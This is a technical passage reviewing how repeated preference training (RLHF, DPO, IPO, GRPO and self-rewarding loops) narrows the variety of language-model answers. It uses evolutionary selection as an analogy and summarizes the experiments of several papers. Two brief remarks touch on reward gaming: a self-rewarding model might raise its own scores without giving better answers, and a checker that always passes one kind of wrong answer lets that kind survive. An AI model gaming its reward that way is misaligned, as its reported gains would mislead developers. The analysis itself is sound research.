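RLHF usually maximises the average reward minus β times the KL divergence from the reference model. The best model for this objective is the one already described for DPO:

$$
\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}
$$

where r(y) is the reward of answer y and Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Substituting this into the objective gives

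$$
\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r] - \beta\, \text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \beta \log Z - \beta\, \text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)
$$

A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only if the two models are the same, so the right-hand side is largest when π equals π*.

In evolutionary terms, this is proportional selection with exp(r/β) as the fitness. Unlike tournament selection, it depends on the size of the gaps between scores. With β at 1, the Loaf's odds rise by a factor of 1.2 against the Crust, which scored 0.2 less, and by a factor of 4.1 against "Ovenbird", which scored 1.4 less.

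No selection rule achieves a higher average reward than exponential weighting for the same KL divergence. If scores follow a bell curve, a gain of 1.16 standard deviations needs a divergence of only 0.67, and the weighting shifts the curve upward without narrowing it. The spread is preserved only because a bell curve has no upper limit. A real model has a finite number of possible answers, so enough selection pressure will concentrate the probability on the one or few with the highest reward.

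Resetting the reference supplies that pressure. If the original model stays the reference and the scorer does not change, the second round has the same optimum as the first and there is nothing left to do. If each new model becomes the next reference, the exponentials multiply:

$$
\pi_T(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\, e^{T r(y)/\beta}
$$

After T rounds the effective penalty is β/T, although in each round the measured divergence from the latest reference may look modest.

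### GRPO and standardised rewards

GRPO samples a group of answers to each prompt. It calculates each answer's advantage by subtracting the group's mean reward from the answer's reward and dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The advantage determines how strongly a training step raises or lowers that answer's probability. The four bakery names have advantages of 1.12, 0.76, −0.49 and −1.39.

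The calculation closely resembles sigma scaling, except that sigma scaling sets an expected number of copies, while GRPO sets how strongly training raises or lowers an answer's probability. Both keep selection from weakening as a population improves. If the gaps between the four scores were all a hundred times smaller, the advantages would be the same. GRPO is therefore a compromise between proportional selection and ranking. Like proportional selection, it preserves the relative sizes of the gaps within a group, but it shares ranking's weakness in that it can give as much weight to a group whose scores differ in the third decimal place as to one whose scores differ by whole points.

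When a program marks answers right or wrong, dividing by the standard deviation gives rare correct answers a large advantage. If one answer in 16 is right, its advantage is 3.9 and each wrong answer's is −0.26. If eight are right, each right answer has an advantage of 1 and each wrong answer has −1.

In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) modelled training with an unreliable checker. In their model, the outcome depends on J, the share of right answers the checker passes minus the share of wrong answers it passes. If J is positive, wrong answers die out. If it is zero, training favours neither right nor wrong answers, and if it is negative, wrong answers take over. Training with a J of 0.5 takes roughly twice as many steps as training with a perfect checker but reaches the same result. Rad and colleagues tested this by training a three-billion-parameter model on Python tasks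 with deliberately corrupted test results. Accuracy on new tasks rose when J was positive and fell when it was negative.

This is reassuring about random errors, but in the model every wrong answer is equally likely to pass. If a checker instead always passes one kind of wrong answer, that kind earns the same reward as a right answer, and nothing in the dynamics removes it.

Small groups add further randomness. The advantages depend on which answers were sampled, so training fluctuates around its expected path, and the size of the fluctuations is inversely proportional to the square root of the group size. Rad and colleagues liken this to genetic drift.

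### What hard labels do to DPO

In theory, DPO has the same optimum as reward maximisation with a penalty, so it should apply the same gap-sensitive rule. This equivalence depends on how people or models label the pairs.

DPO's derivation uses the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance that one answer beats another is the logistic function σ of the difference between their rewards. By the invented scores, the Loaf should beat the Crust in 55 per cent of comparisons and beat "Ovenbird" in 80 per cent. If the training data contained wins in these proportions, the loss would have a minimum at a definite point. With β at 0.1, the odds of the Loaf over the Crust would have risen by a factor of e², or 7.4, at that point.

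In self-labelled training, developers usually compare the scores of two answers and mark the higher-scoring one as chosen every time. This hard label is the same whether the gap between the scores is 0.2 or 1.4. The loss for such a pair is −log σ(βh), where h is the logarithm of the factor by which the odds have changed. The loss keeps falling as h grows, so no finite h minimizes it.

*A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) shows that if one answer always beats another, the reward difference that fits the data is infinite, so the optimal model never gives the losing answer, however strong the penalty. The penalty's strength, β, then no longer determines where training ends. In practice, the model is restrained because training stops and because each pair loses influence once the model ranks it correctly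 by a wide margin, which is very large when β is 0.1.

Human labels can produce the same problem by accident. Suppose people prefer one answer 80 per cent of the time, and the developers collect three comparisons. All three will favour that answer about half the time (0.8³ = 0.51), and the data will then look as if the preference were certain. Collecting more human comparisons would reveal the disagreement and the size of the gap, but repeating the comparison with a fixed reward model adds no information, because the model gives the same two scores each time.

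Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues suggest that standard RLHF suffers less from this problem because its reward model never fits the data perfectly, so the learned rewards stay finite and the KL penalty can still counterbalance them. A team that uses a reward model to label DPO pairs discards those finite rewards and keeps only which answer won. Some methods retain information about the difference in reward between the two answers by training on the reward model's estimated win probability instead of a hard label.

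DPO with hard labels is therefore a rank-based method, and the way developers build pairs determines which part of the ranking it acts on. Suppose they sample n answers and pair the best with the worst. An answer at position u in the ranking, where 0 is the worst and 1 is the best, is chosen at a rate of nu^(n−1) and rejected at a rate of n(1−u)^(n−1). At the start of training every pair has the same weight, so the net push on the answer is proportional to the difference between these rates. For n = 2, the difference is 4u − 2, which is linear in u, as in linear ranking. For n = 16, only 1 per cent of chosen answers come from the bottom three quarters of the ranking, and only 1 per cent of rejected answers come from the top three quarters, so the middle half gets almost no direct training.

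### IPO and its limits

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues proposed identity preference optimisation (IPO) as a remedy. It replaces the reward by a win rate: the chance that an answer beats another one drawn from the sampled answers. A win rate cannot exceed 1, so the penalty always has a finite quantity to work against. The optimal model is

$$
\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{w(y)/\beta}
$$

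where w(y) is the win rate. Developers can train towards it directly by minimising (h − 1/(2β))² for each pair. The loss now has a target. With β at 0.1, IPO tries to raise the odds of the chosen answer against the rejected one by a factor of e⁵, or 148, and penalises going further.

Under hard labels, an answer's win rate is its position in the ranking, so IPO becomes exponential ranking. If the model draws all four bakery names equally often and β is 0.1, each step down the ranking divides an answer's probability by about 12, whether the scores on that step differ by 0.2 or by 0.7. IPO restores control over the strength of selection, but it does not recover the sizes of the score gaps, which hard labels discard.

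*Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) shows that IPO's fixed target can leave the rejected answer more probable than the chosen one, even when the loss is zero. The target adds a constant margin to whatever preference the reference model already has. If the reference model gives the rejected answer a thousand times the probability of the chosen one, a factor of 148 in the chosen answer's favor does not reverse the order.

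IPO's restraint also applies to one round at a time. In *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, Chen, He and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when the trained model supplies the next round's samples and becomes its reference. They proved that when preferences follow a consistent order, the entropy of the answers can collapse if the updates are aggressive and most samples come from the current model. If preferences run in a circle, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A, the model can oscillate without settling. They found similar behaviour in DPO, and they also identified settings that keep the loop stable.

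This is partly because an answer's win rate depends on which answers it competes against. Suppose two good answers, with rewards of 2 and 1, are in a population of almost entirely poor answers with a reward of −4. Under the Bradley–Terry model, both good answers beat the poor ones more than 99 per cent of the time, and their win rates differ by only 0.004. Once the poor answers have gone and each good answer makes up half the population, their win rates differ by 0.23, so selection between them is over fifty times stronger even though their rewards haven't changed. Chen and colleagues prove a general version of this for preferences with a few good answers and a long tail of bad ones, showing that training pushes the top answers further apart the more the sampling favours them.

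### Do gentler rules avoid collapse?

Selection rules that use the size of the gaps are slower than tournaments, but they do not preserve variety in the long run, as Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024) prove in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*.

Their model is based on image generators such as Midjourney, which show a user four pictures and let the user pick one to enlarge. The chosen pictures end up in datasets that developers use to train later generators. In each round, the current model produces K items, and a user picks one at random with probability proportional to exp(r). The next model learns to reproduce the distribution of picked items exactly. The selection rule is a softened tournament, in which the better item is more likely to win but can lose.

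When each contest has K candidates, one round can multiply an item's probability by at most K, since an item can at best win every contest it enters. As K grows without limit, the rule becomes exponential weighting with β = 1, and t rounds of it are equivalent to reward maximisation with a penalty of 1/t. In this limit, imitating curated data is the same process as maximising reward with a reset reference, even though imitation never computes a reward gradient and uses no rejected examples.

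For any K of at least 2, Ferbach and colleagues show that the average of e^r rises in each round by at least

$$
\frac{K-1}{K} \cdot \frac{\text{Var}(e^{r})}{e^{r_*}}
$$

where r* is the highest reward that the initial model can reach. Improvement feeds on variation in reward. The average cannot rise for ever, so the variance must shrink to nothing. If the initial model gives top-reward items with some positive probability, the process converges to the initial model restricted to those items. All the others disappear.

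Answers tied for the highest score keep their original proportions to one another, so if a prompt has a thousand equally good best answers, all thousand survive. But a reward model almost never gives two different texts exactly the same score. With language models, therefore, one answer almost always scores highest, if only slightly, and eventually it is the only one left.

Mixing in original data prevents this. Suppose each round's training data consist of one part original data to λ parts curated output, and the initial model matches the original data. Ferbach and colleagues prove that the average of e^r still ends up higher than it started. Every item also keeps at least 1/(1+λ) of its original probability, because original data make up that fraction of each round's training data. This is like migration from a wild population into a breeding one. With equal parts, "Ovenbird" could never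 fall below half its initial share, but the rest of the probability can still concentrate on the favourites.

If every rule that keeps responding to score differences ends at the top answers, the choice of rule mainly affects how fast it gets there and how it responds to errors. Under exponential weighting with a reset reference, the best type of answer needs about 10.8 × β/Δ rounds to grow from 1 per cent of the answers to 99.8 per cent, where Δ is its reward advantage. With β at 0.1, that is five or six rounds for an advantage of 0.2 and about 1,080 for 0.001. Tournaments of five need four rounds in both cases.

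Developers who run only a few rounds would therefore see a large difference between the rules when advantages are small. The difference shrinks if the scores contain random errors that are redrawn each time an answer is scored, because the worse of two close answers then wins some tournaments, and the win rate depends on the size of the gap. A deterministic scorer has no such random errors, so the difference remains.

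### When training follows the replicator equation

So far each round has jumped straight to its optimum. Online methods such as GRPO instead take many small steps, and the natural description is a rate of change. Biologists use the replicator equation:

$$
\frac{dp_i}{dt} = p_i \left( r_i - \bar r \right)
$$

Here p_i is the share of type i, r_i its fitness and r̄ the average fitness of the population. Types that do better than average grow, at a relative rate equal to their advantage. The equation has an exact solution, which Ahmadi, Parthasarathi and Cui (2026), in *Beyond Mode-Seeking RL*, use to describe how training concentrates probability:

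$$
p_i(t) = \frac{p_i(0)\, e^{r_i t}}{\sum_j p_j(0)\, e^{r_j t}}
$$

This is exponential weighting again, with time in place of T/β. Two types with the same reward keep their ratio for ever.

Some learning rules follow the replicator equation. In cross-learning, a learner takes an action and then moves that action's probability towards 1 by a fraction proportional to the payoff. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, recounts Börgers and Sarin's 1997 proof that the average course of cross-learning follows the replicator equation as the steps become small. Rad and colleagues obtain the same limit for small updates with a KL penalty for moving away from the current model. Natural gradient ascent, which measures the size of a step by the change in the model's answers instead of its parameters, also has this limit.

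*A Theoretical Lens for RL-Tuned Language Models via Energy-Based Models* (2025) derives replicator-like dynamics for the case where training penalizes moving away from a fixed reference model. The penalty changes an answer's effective fitness to its reward minus β times the logarithm of the ratio of its current probability to its probability under the reference. An answer's fitness therefore falls as its probability rises, and the process converges to the usual optimum of the penalized objective, which retains some diversity.

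Ordinary policy gradients adjust the numbers, called logits, from which the model computes its probabilities. In the idealised case, each answer has its own logit, and the model exponentiates the logits and divides each result by the total. Gradient ascent changes the logit of answer i at the rate p_i(r_i − r̄), where p_i is the answer's probability, r_i is its reward and r̄ is the average reward. The factor p_i appears because a common answer is sampled more often and so receives more updates. If two answers have the same above-average reward, the probability of the more common one therefore grows faster, even in proportion to its current value.

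To see the size of the effect, suppose a model gives one right answer 40 per cent of the time, another right answer 20 per cent and a wrong answer 40 per cent. Both processes gradually eliminate the wrong answer. The table shows how often the model gives each answer when the wrong one has fallen to 1 per cent.

| Answer | At the start | Replicator equation | Ordinary gradient ascent |
|---|---|---|---|
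| First right answer | 40% | 66% | 88% |
| Second right answer | 20% | 33% | 11% |
| Wrong answer | 40% | 1% | 1% |

The ratio between the two right answers is still two to one under the replicator equation, but it has grown to eight to one under ordinary gradients, even though both get the same score. GRPO's division by the standard deviation would change only how fast the model moves along the ordinary-gradient path.

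Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, prove that this widening always happens between equally good options that start with different shares, as long as some worse option exists. They leave open whether the leading option ends up with the entire share. Rad and colleagues conclude that it does when rewards are right-or-wrong, with the right answer that was most common at the start eventually displacing all others. At any moment, a right answer's share of the right answers grows only if it exceeds the sum of the squares of all their shares. With three right answers at 50, 30 and 20 per cent, the sum is 0.38, so only the first one's share grows. The wrong answers become more evenly spread as they disappear.

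The two equations give different reasons to expect diversity collapse. Under the replicator equation, variety falls only because some answers score higher than others. Under ordinary gradients, equally good answers also displace one another, and a better scorer would not prevent this. The displacement slows as errors disappear, because advantages are zero when all answers earn the same reward.

Real models fit neither description exactly, because their answers share weights and no answer has a logit of its own. Barzdukas and colleagues tested the broader idea of selection among existing types on a one-billion-parameter model. They first taught it to answer as one of two characters with about equal probability. "Alice" answered questions labelled A correctly and refused those labelled B, and "Bob" did the reverse. They then rewarded correct answers to questions labelled A, without rewarding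 either name, and the model came to answer only as Alice. Accuracy on the A questions rose from 40 to 63 per cent, and accuracy on the B questions, which were identical apart from the label, fell from 40 per cent to zero.

Alice had the higher reward, so the experiment confirms selection but doesn't test what happens between characters with equal rewards. A second experiment comes closer to testing this. Two of its characters could answer questions dated 2025, and they started at 15 and 5 per cent of the mixture. Only the rarer one could also answer questions dated 2026. After training on 2025 questions, the model still did poorly on 2026 ones. This fits both ordinary gradients and the replicator equation, under which the rarer character would never have exceeded a quarter of their combined share. Training on 2026 questions then improved performance on them, so the rarer character had probably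 not vanished.

### A guarantee for self-rewarding training

Some methods reward an answer solely by the probability the model assigns to it. Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026) analyse this kind of training in *Why Self-Rewarding Works* and conclude that repeated rounds stabilise the model and overcome a poor start.

In the analysis by Fu and colleagues, the reward for an answer is the logarithm of the probability that the current model gives it. When the current model is also the reference, the optimum of a round raises every probability to the power 1 + 1/β and rescales the results to add up to 1. Starting from shares of 40, 30, 20 and 10 per cent, one round with β at 1 gives 53, 30, 13 and 3 per cent. With β at 0.1, the first answer's share rises to 96 per cent. The result does not cover models that judge their own answers by writing out a score, as in the experiments by Yuan and colleagues.

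The theorem concerns the share of prompts on which the final model gives its own likeliest answer with a probability of at most 1 − δ. Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, the bound on this share is

$$
\frac{1}{\gamma \delta \sqrt{m}} \left[ \frac{1}{\sqrt{c}} + \frac{\sqrt{\kappa_0}}{(1+\sqrt{mc})^{(T-1)/2}} \right]
$$

where m is the number of training examples per round and T the number of rounds. The quantity κ₀ measures how unsure the starting model is: it is the average, over prompts, of 1 divided by the probability of the likeliest answer. The second term in the brackets shrinks exponentially with T, and this is why Fu and colleagues say that the loop overcomes a poor start.

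Several assumptions support the bound:

- The family of models contains the exact optimum of each round.
- On every prompt and in every round, the likeliest answer has a probability of at least c.
- The likeliest answer always leads the runner-up by a margin, γ, in log-probability.
- Beta is small, at most of the order of 1/√m.

Because the second assumption also covers the starting model, κ₀ can never exceed 1/c, and the term that shrinks is never larger than the term that stays. Extra rounds can therefore cut the expression in brackets by at most half.

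When this training succeeds, the model gives one answer nearly all the time. Fu and colleagues describe this as internal consistency and as a safeguard against collapse. By the definition used elsewhere for language models, it is also a diversity collapse on every prompt where the training succeeds. The quality of the surviving answer depends on the starting model. Sharpening can help a great deal with arithmetic, where a model's most likely answer is often right, but when the task is to name a bakery, it just makes the model give the most predictable name nearly every time.

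### Where DPO stops resembling copying

The winner's share grows in every copying model, but DPO does not guarantee this. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) notes that both DPO and IPO control the ratio between the chosen and the rejected answer, not the probability of either. If both answers start at 10 per cent, and the chosen one falls to 5 per cent while the rejected one falls to 0.5 per cent, the odds between them improve tenfold and the loss goes down. The chosen answer is nevertheless half as likely as before, and 14.5 percentage points of probability have moved to answers outside the pair.

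Training might go this way because a probability cannot rise above 1. A preferred answer that starts at 10 per cent can become at most ten times more probable, but the rejected answer can become a billion times less probable. Hard labels with a low β require changes in the odds on that scale. For short answers, nearly all of the change has to come from making the rejected answer less probable. Long answers start with tiny probabilities, so there is more room to make the preferred answer more probable.

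If the chosen and rejected answers in a DPO pair begin with the same hundred words, the probabilities of those words cancel out of the loss, and training acts directly only on what follows. DPO therefore selects for the differences between the two answers rather than for the whole chosen answer. It also lowers the probability of text that resembles the rejected answer.

The loss does not determine where the displaced probability goes. It may go to variants of the chosen answer or to unscored text. If the developers sample again, they can score some of that text in the next round and correct the worst of it, but if they train for a long time on one fixed set of pairs, nothing in the data will correct it.

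## Experiments that follow diversity over several rounds

If selection drives the loop, the spread of scores within each prompt should shrink over repeated rounds, because every round makes low-scoring answers rarer. Gains should slow as the spread shrinks, because the same selection intensity then raises the mean score by less. Variety should also fall faster when the model writes more answers per prompt, because selection is stronger in larger tournaments.

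Hardly any researchers designed experiments to test these predictions. Most people who ran these training loops wanted a better model, so they reported win rates or accuracy after every round and measured diversity only occasionally.

### The first self-rewarding models

Yuan and colleagues started from Llama 2 70B, an open model from Meta, and trained it on human-written answers and on examples of how to judge answers. The resulting model, M1, wrote four answers to each new prompt and scored each answer three times. The researchers averaged the three scores and paired the best answer with the worst, unless the two were tied. DPO on 3,964 of these pairs, with β = 0.1, produced M2. M2 then wrote and scored the answers for another 6,942 pairs, and DPO on those produced M3. The experiment therefore had only two rounds of preference training.

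| | M1 | M2 | M3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate against GPT-4 Turbo | 9.9% | 15.4% | 20.4% |
| Average answer length | 1,092 | 1,552 | 2,552 |
| Agreement with human rankings when judging pairs | 78.7% | 80.4% | 81.7% |
| Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems | 60.3% | 59.3% | 57.7% |

The win rates come from AlpacaEval 2.0, a test in which GPT-4 compares a model's answers to 805 prompts with those of GPT-4 Turbo. By this measure, the model improved almost as much in the second round as in the first. In direct comparisons between successive models, the gains slowed slightly. M2 beat M1 on 55.5 per cent of test prompts and lost on 11.7 per cent, a margin of 44 points. M3's margin over M2 was 35 points, even though the round that produced M3 used 75 per cent more pairs.

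Length may explain part of both gains. M3's answers were more than twice as long as M1's, and Yuan and colleagues point out that estimates of quality are known to rise with length. They also judged answers to 50 prompts themselves, without knowing which model had written them. The later models again did better, but people can favour long answers too.

Yuan and colleagues did not measure how much a model's answers to the same prompt varied, or how the spread of scores changed between rounds, so the best-known experiment on this loop is relevant only to the prediction about gains. They also left open what happens over more rounds, and whether the model could learn to raise its own scores without giving better answers.

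### The gap between chosen and rejected answers

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models*, ran the same kind of loop for four rounds and examined the training pairs. Their main model, Llama 3.1 8B, wrote seven answers to each prompt, scored them and was then trained on the best and worst with DPO. To make scores comparable across rounds, they had GPT-4o-mini rescore the chosen and rejected answers. The average gap between their scores shrank ninefold over the four rounds. The answers also became more similar, as measured by the cosine similarity of their last-layer features, the vectors the network computes just before it predicts the next token.

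This is the expected effect of selection. If scores follow a bell curve, the best and worst of seven answers lie about 2.7 standard deviations apart on average, so a gap nine times smaller would mean the standard deviation had shrunk by the same factor. But the gap could also shrink for two other reasons. The scoring scale stops at five points, so once most answers are good, even large differences between them produce only small differences in score. The model also picked the pairs by its own scores, and if those came to agree less with GPT-4o-mini's, the gap in GPT-4o-mini's scores would narrow even if the answers stayed just as varied.

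Wang and colleagues argue that the convergence also weakens training. For one pair, the gradient of the DPO loss is

$$
\nabla_\theta L = -\beta\,[1-\sigma(\beta h)]\,\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big]
$$

where h is again the logarithm of the factor by which training has changed the odds between the two answers. The first bracket is one half at the start of every round, whether the scorer rated the answers far apart or close together. The second bracket subtracts the direction that would make the rejected answer more probable from the direction that would make the chosen one more probable. In a late round of the bakery example, the best and worst answers might be two paragraphs in praise of "The Golden Loaf" that differ in a few words. The two directions would then nearly coincide and cancel.

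Wang and colleagues prove that the size of the second bracket is at most a constant times the distance between the network's internal representations of the two answers. The constant depends on the pair, so the theorem does not establish how fast the gradient shrinks, but it does show that training weakens because the answers become more alike. DPO with hard labels ignores the size of the score gap, so a narrower gap would not weaken training if the answers stayed different.

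Their remedy takes the two halves of the pair from different versions of the model:

1. The current model and the original one each write seven answers to a prompt, and the current model scores all fourteen.
2. The current model's best answer becomes the chosen one. The worst of the fourteen becomes the rejected one.
3. DPO on these pairs produces a temporary "future" model, which writes seven more answers. If the best of them outscores the chosen answer, it takes its place.
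4. The current model trains on the improved pairs, and the temporary model is no longer needed.

Each round of the new method requires two training runs, so Wang and colleagues compared two rounds of it with four of ordinary self-rewarding. Llama 3.1 8B reached a win rate of 29.4 per cent on AlpacaEval 2.0 with the new method and 19.7 per cent with ordinary self-rewarding. Most of the benefit came from the old rejected answers, since four rounds that used them without the future model reached 29.1 per cent.

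In evolutionary terms, the remedy compares individuals from different generations. Selection within one generation reduces the variation it depends on, but the current generation keeps moving further from the first. With old rejected answers and no future model, the win rate rose by 5.7, 8.1, 7.5 and 1.9 points in successive rounds, compared with 5.0, 4.7, 1.4 and 2.6 under ordinary self-rewarding. The remedy therefore delayed the slowdown but didn't prevent it. It may or may not preserve variety among answers to the same prompt, since a model that gave one good answer every time would still differ clearly from the first model.

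*When Policy Entropy Constraint Fails* (2026) tracked the spread of rewards more directly, during GRPO training of image generators that turn random noise into pictures. The standard deviation of the rewards and the variance of the samples both fell during training. The entropy of the model's individual steps stayed constant because a preset noise schedule fixes it, so monitoring that entropy alone would not have revealed either decline.

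### Variety among correct solutions

The fullest round-by-round record of diversity is in *Progress or Regress?* by Wu, Li and Liu (2024). They trained three models of seven or eight billion parameters on common-sense questions, two sets of mathematics problems and programming tasks. In each round, the model wrote fifty answers per problem, and they marked each answer right or wrong by comparing it with the known solution. One loop trained the model to imitate the right answers, a second used DPO on pairs of one right and one wrong answer, and a third alternated between the two methods.

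Accuracy on the first attempt generally rose for four or five rounds and then levelled off or slipped. On GSM8K, five rounds of imitation raised Llama 2 7B's accuracy by 12.3 points to 53.9 per cent. Wu and colleagues also measured diversity in one model, Mistral 7B, using the share of distinct n-grams, embedding distance and the share of distinct equations in the mathematical solutions. All three measures fell over the rounds in all three loops, among both right and wrong answers. They plotted these declines without giving the values for each round.

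They then tested whether the later models had learned anything new. They collected the problems that a later model solved on its first attempt but the first model had not, and gave the first model up to 64 attempts at each. It solved nearly all of them. This means little for the common-sense questions, which are multiple-choice, because 64 guesses would almost certainly include the right option. The mathematics results are better evidence that the loop mostly increased the frequency of solutions the model could already find, as expected from selection without new mutations.

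After training on GSM8K, the models had mixed results on an unfamiliar algebra test with five levels of difficulty. Accuracy fell in the imitation loop and the alternating loop. It rose under repeated DPO, but the relative gap between the easiest and hardest levels widened. Wu and colleagues conclude that DPO gained on simple problems at the expense of complex ones, but the relative gap can widen even when accuracy improves on both. For example, if accuracy rises from 50 to 70 per cent on the easiest level and from 20 to 25 per cent on the hardest, the relative gap grows from 60 to 64 per cent. Wu and colleagues also suggest that the loss of variety may have caused the poor transfer, but they did not test this.

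In the imitation loop, the right answers became more alike from round to round. A simple selection account does not explain this, because the loop's fixed threshold should leave the relative shares of those answers unchanged.

The sampling settings may partly explain the loss of diversity. Wu and colleagues used a temperature of 0.75, which raises the probability of every token to the power 4/3 and rescales the results, so likely tokens become likelier. They also excluded the least likely tokens. A model that imitates such samples learns the sharpened distribution, and the next round sharpens it again. After four rounds the exponents would compound to about 3.2, even if no answers were scored. Yuan and colleagues sampled in much the same way, with a temperature of 0.7. Wang and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 1 without excluding any tokens, so this effect cannot have narrowed their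 pairs.

*The Reasoning-Creativity Trade-off* (2026) derives a different reason from a mathematical model of training. When a model imitates its own correct solutions, the logarithm of the ratio between two of them changes at the rate

$$
\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{p_a}{p_b} = \frac{p_a - p_b}{\rho}
$$

where p_a and p_b are the shares of the two solutions among all answers and ρ is the total share of correct ones. Whichever solution is ahead pulls further ahead, as under ordinary gradient ascent. If two solutions make up 40 and 20 per cent of answers and there are no other correct ones, the rate is one third. As the first approaches 100 per cent, the rate approaches 1.

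The same analysis predicts that DPO makes the preferred answers equally probable and that GRPO preserves the proportions of correct answers, except for drift. The results of Wu and colleagues only weakly support the predicted difference between imitation and DPO. Repeated DPO preserved slightly more variety in meaning than imitation did, but variety among correct answers still fell, whereas a move towards equal probabilities should have raised it.

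### How much one round does

Some of the diversity lost over several rounds should already be gone after the first round. Kirk and colleagues provide a baseline for this because they trained only once, against a fixed reward model. Their LLaMA 7B models summarised Reddit posts, and they fitted the reward model to about 64,000 human comparisons. After training, answers to the same prompt were much less varied in both wording and meaning. A third measure, how often sentences from different answers contradict or imply one another, showed no meaningful difference.

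Kirk and colleagues also tried best-of-16 sampling, which uses the reward model to pick one of 16 summaries and involves no training afterwards. Across prompts, the picked summaries were at least as varied as the supervised model's in both wording and meaning, while those from the model trained by reinforcement learning were less varied. The reward model's preferences alone therefore cannot explain the across-prompt loss, and something about the training must contribute. They did not report the same comparison within prompts, where the loss was largest.

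Another of their results contradicts the theory of the KL penalty, which predicts that within-prompt variety rises with the penalty. When they raised the penalty, variety fell and the summaries got worse. They offer no explanation. The theory describes the optimum for a given penalty, so its prediction may not hold when training stops before reaching that optimum.

In initial experiments with models that follow general instructions, Kirk and colleagues found no meaningful difference in diversity between supervised training and reinforcement learning. They suspect that this is because their measures suit single sentences better than long answers. The models trained by reinforcement learning also wrote longer answers, which makes the comparison harder. The baseline for a single round therefore comes mainly from experiments on summaries, while Yuan and colleagues and Wang and colleagues trained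 their models on general instructions over repeated rounds. *DIVE* (2025), which presents a method for keeping answers varied, assumes that losses of diversity accumulate over rounds.

### Online training

When the model samples new answers at every training step, diversity falls early. In *Scaling Up RL* (2025), the entropy of a model trained with plain GRPO dropped sharply near the start and stayed low. A small KL penalty helped preserve entropy, in contrast to what Kirk and colleagues found. The two studies differ in training method, task and measure, so they don't show how the penalty affects diversity in general.

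Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, trained Llama 3.1 8B with DPO and varied only the length of the round, which is the number of training steps between updates to the weights used for sampling. The table gives accuracy on a mathematics test and the length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0.

| Training | Mathematics | AlpacaEval 2.0 |
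|---|---|---|
| None | 47.4% | 27.3% |
| DPO on one fixed set of answers | 53.7% | 53.2% |
| DPO, new sampler every 10 steps | 57.2% | 81.6% |
| DPO, new sampler every step | 58.7% | 83.1% |
| GRPO | 58.1% | 75.2% |

Most of the benefit came from resampling, and it made little difference whether this happened every ten steps or every step. This fits the idea that selection compounds when the model generates new samples, while a fixed set of answers allows selection only once. But it also fits the simpler explanation that a model learns more from its current mistakes than from old ones.

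Lanchantin and colleagues also tracked next-token entropy. In online DPO with a fixed reference model, it collapsed further on mathematics than on general instructions, even though the selection rule for mathematics was gentler. They paired any right answer with any wrong one for mathematics, whereas for general instructions they paired the answers that a reward model scored highest and lowest. The tasks probably matter more than the rule here, since a mathematics problem has one right result and a request for advice has many good answers.

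Some online runs show only a small loss of diversity. *REI* (2026) trained a model to generate ideas using the history of code repositories, and compared seven training methods over 50 steps. The share of distinct two-word sequences fell by about 2 per cent with its own method and by 3 to 8 per cent with the others. Self-BLEU also stayed low, which means the model's outputs continued to share little wording. However, 50 steps is a short run, and similar ideas can appear in different words, so the loss in diversity of meaning could be larger than these figures suggest.

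### More answers per prompt

None of these experiments tests whether sampling more answers per prompt speeds up the collapse. Yuan and colleagues sampled four answers, Wang and colleagues seven and Wu and colleagues fifty, but they also used different models, tasks and scorers. To isolate the effect, someone would have to vary the number of answers while keeping the model, prompts and number of pairs the same.

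If scores follow a bell curve, the average gap between the best and worst answers is 2.1 standard deviations with four answers, 2.7 with seven, 3.5 with sixteen and 4.5 with fifty. Quadrupling the number of answers from four to sixteen would widen the gap by about 70 per cent, so even a well-controlled experiment might find only a moderate effect after a single round.

These figures don't apply to the loops of Wu and colleagues, because every answer there is either right or wrong. Fifty samples give more pairs than four, but the pairs are no more extreme. The extra samples mainly add harder problems to the training. If a model solves a problem 2 per cent of the time, four attempts include a right answer in 8 per cent of cases and fifty attempts in 64 per cent. A larger sample could therefore preserve rare solutions that a smaller one would miss.

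### Why gains slow down

The prediction that gains will slow has the most supporting data. Wang and colleagues ran ordinary self-rewarding on five models and reported the AlpacaEval 2.0 win rate after every round.

| Model | Before | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 2.9% | 3.9% | 2.9% | 2.7% | 3.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.0% | 11.0% | 15.7% | 17.1% | 19.7% |
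| Llama 3.1 70B | 12.8% | 22.9% | 28.2% | 29.9% | 32.9% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 7.7% | 12.9% | 15.5% | 15.7% | 18.1% |
| Mistral 7B | 8.5% | 15.1% | 17.7% | 24.1% | 27.6% |

The first round brought the largest gain for every model, though Mistral 7B gained almost as much in the third. The smallest model hardly improved. The slowdown also appeared when a separate, fixed judge with 13 billion parameters scored the answers, so flaws in self-judging do not fully explain it. With that judge, Llama 3.1 8B gained 8.4, 8.5, 5.3 and 0.9 points in successive rounds.

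If gains were proportional to the spread of scores, and the ninefold narrowing of the gap measured that spread, the fourth round should have raised Llama 3.1 8B's win rate by about a ninth as much as the first, or 0.6 points. It rose by 2.6 points, about half as much as in the first round. Chance alone can move a win rate of this size by about 1.4 points, so one model's result is weak evidence. But the 70-billion-parameter Llama, Qwen and Mistral also gained between 30 and 52 per cent as much in the fourth round as in the first. Wang and colleagues reported the shrinking gap only for the 8-billion-parameter model, and win rates and scores are different scales. Still, the comparison suggests that the five-point scale exaggerated the loss of useful variation.

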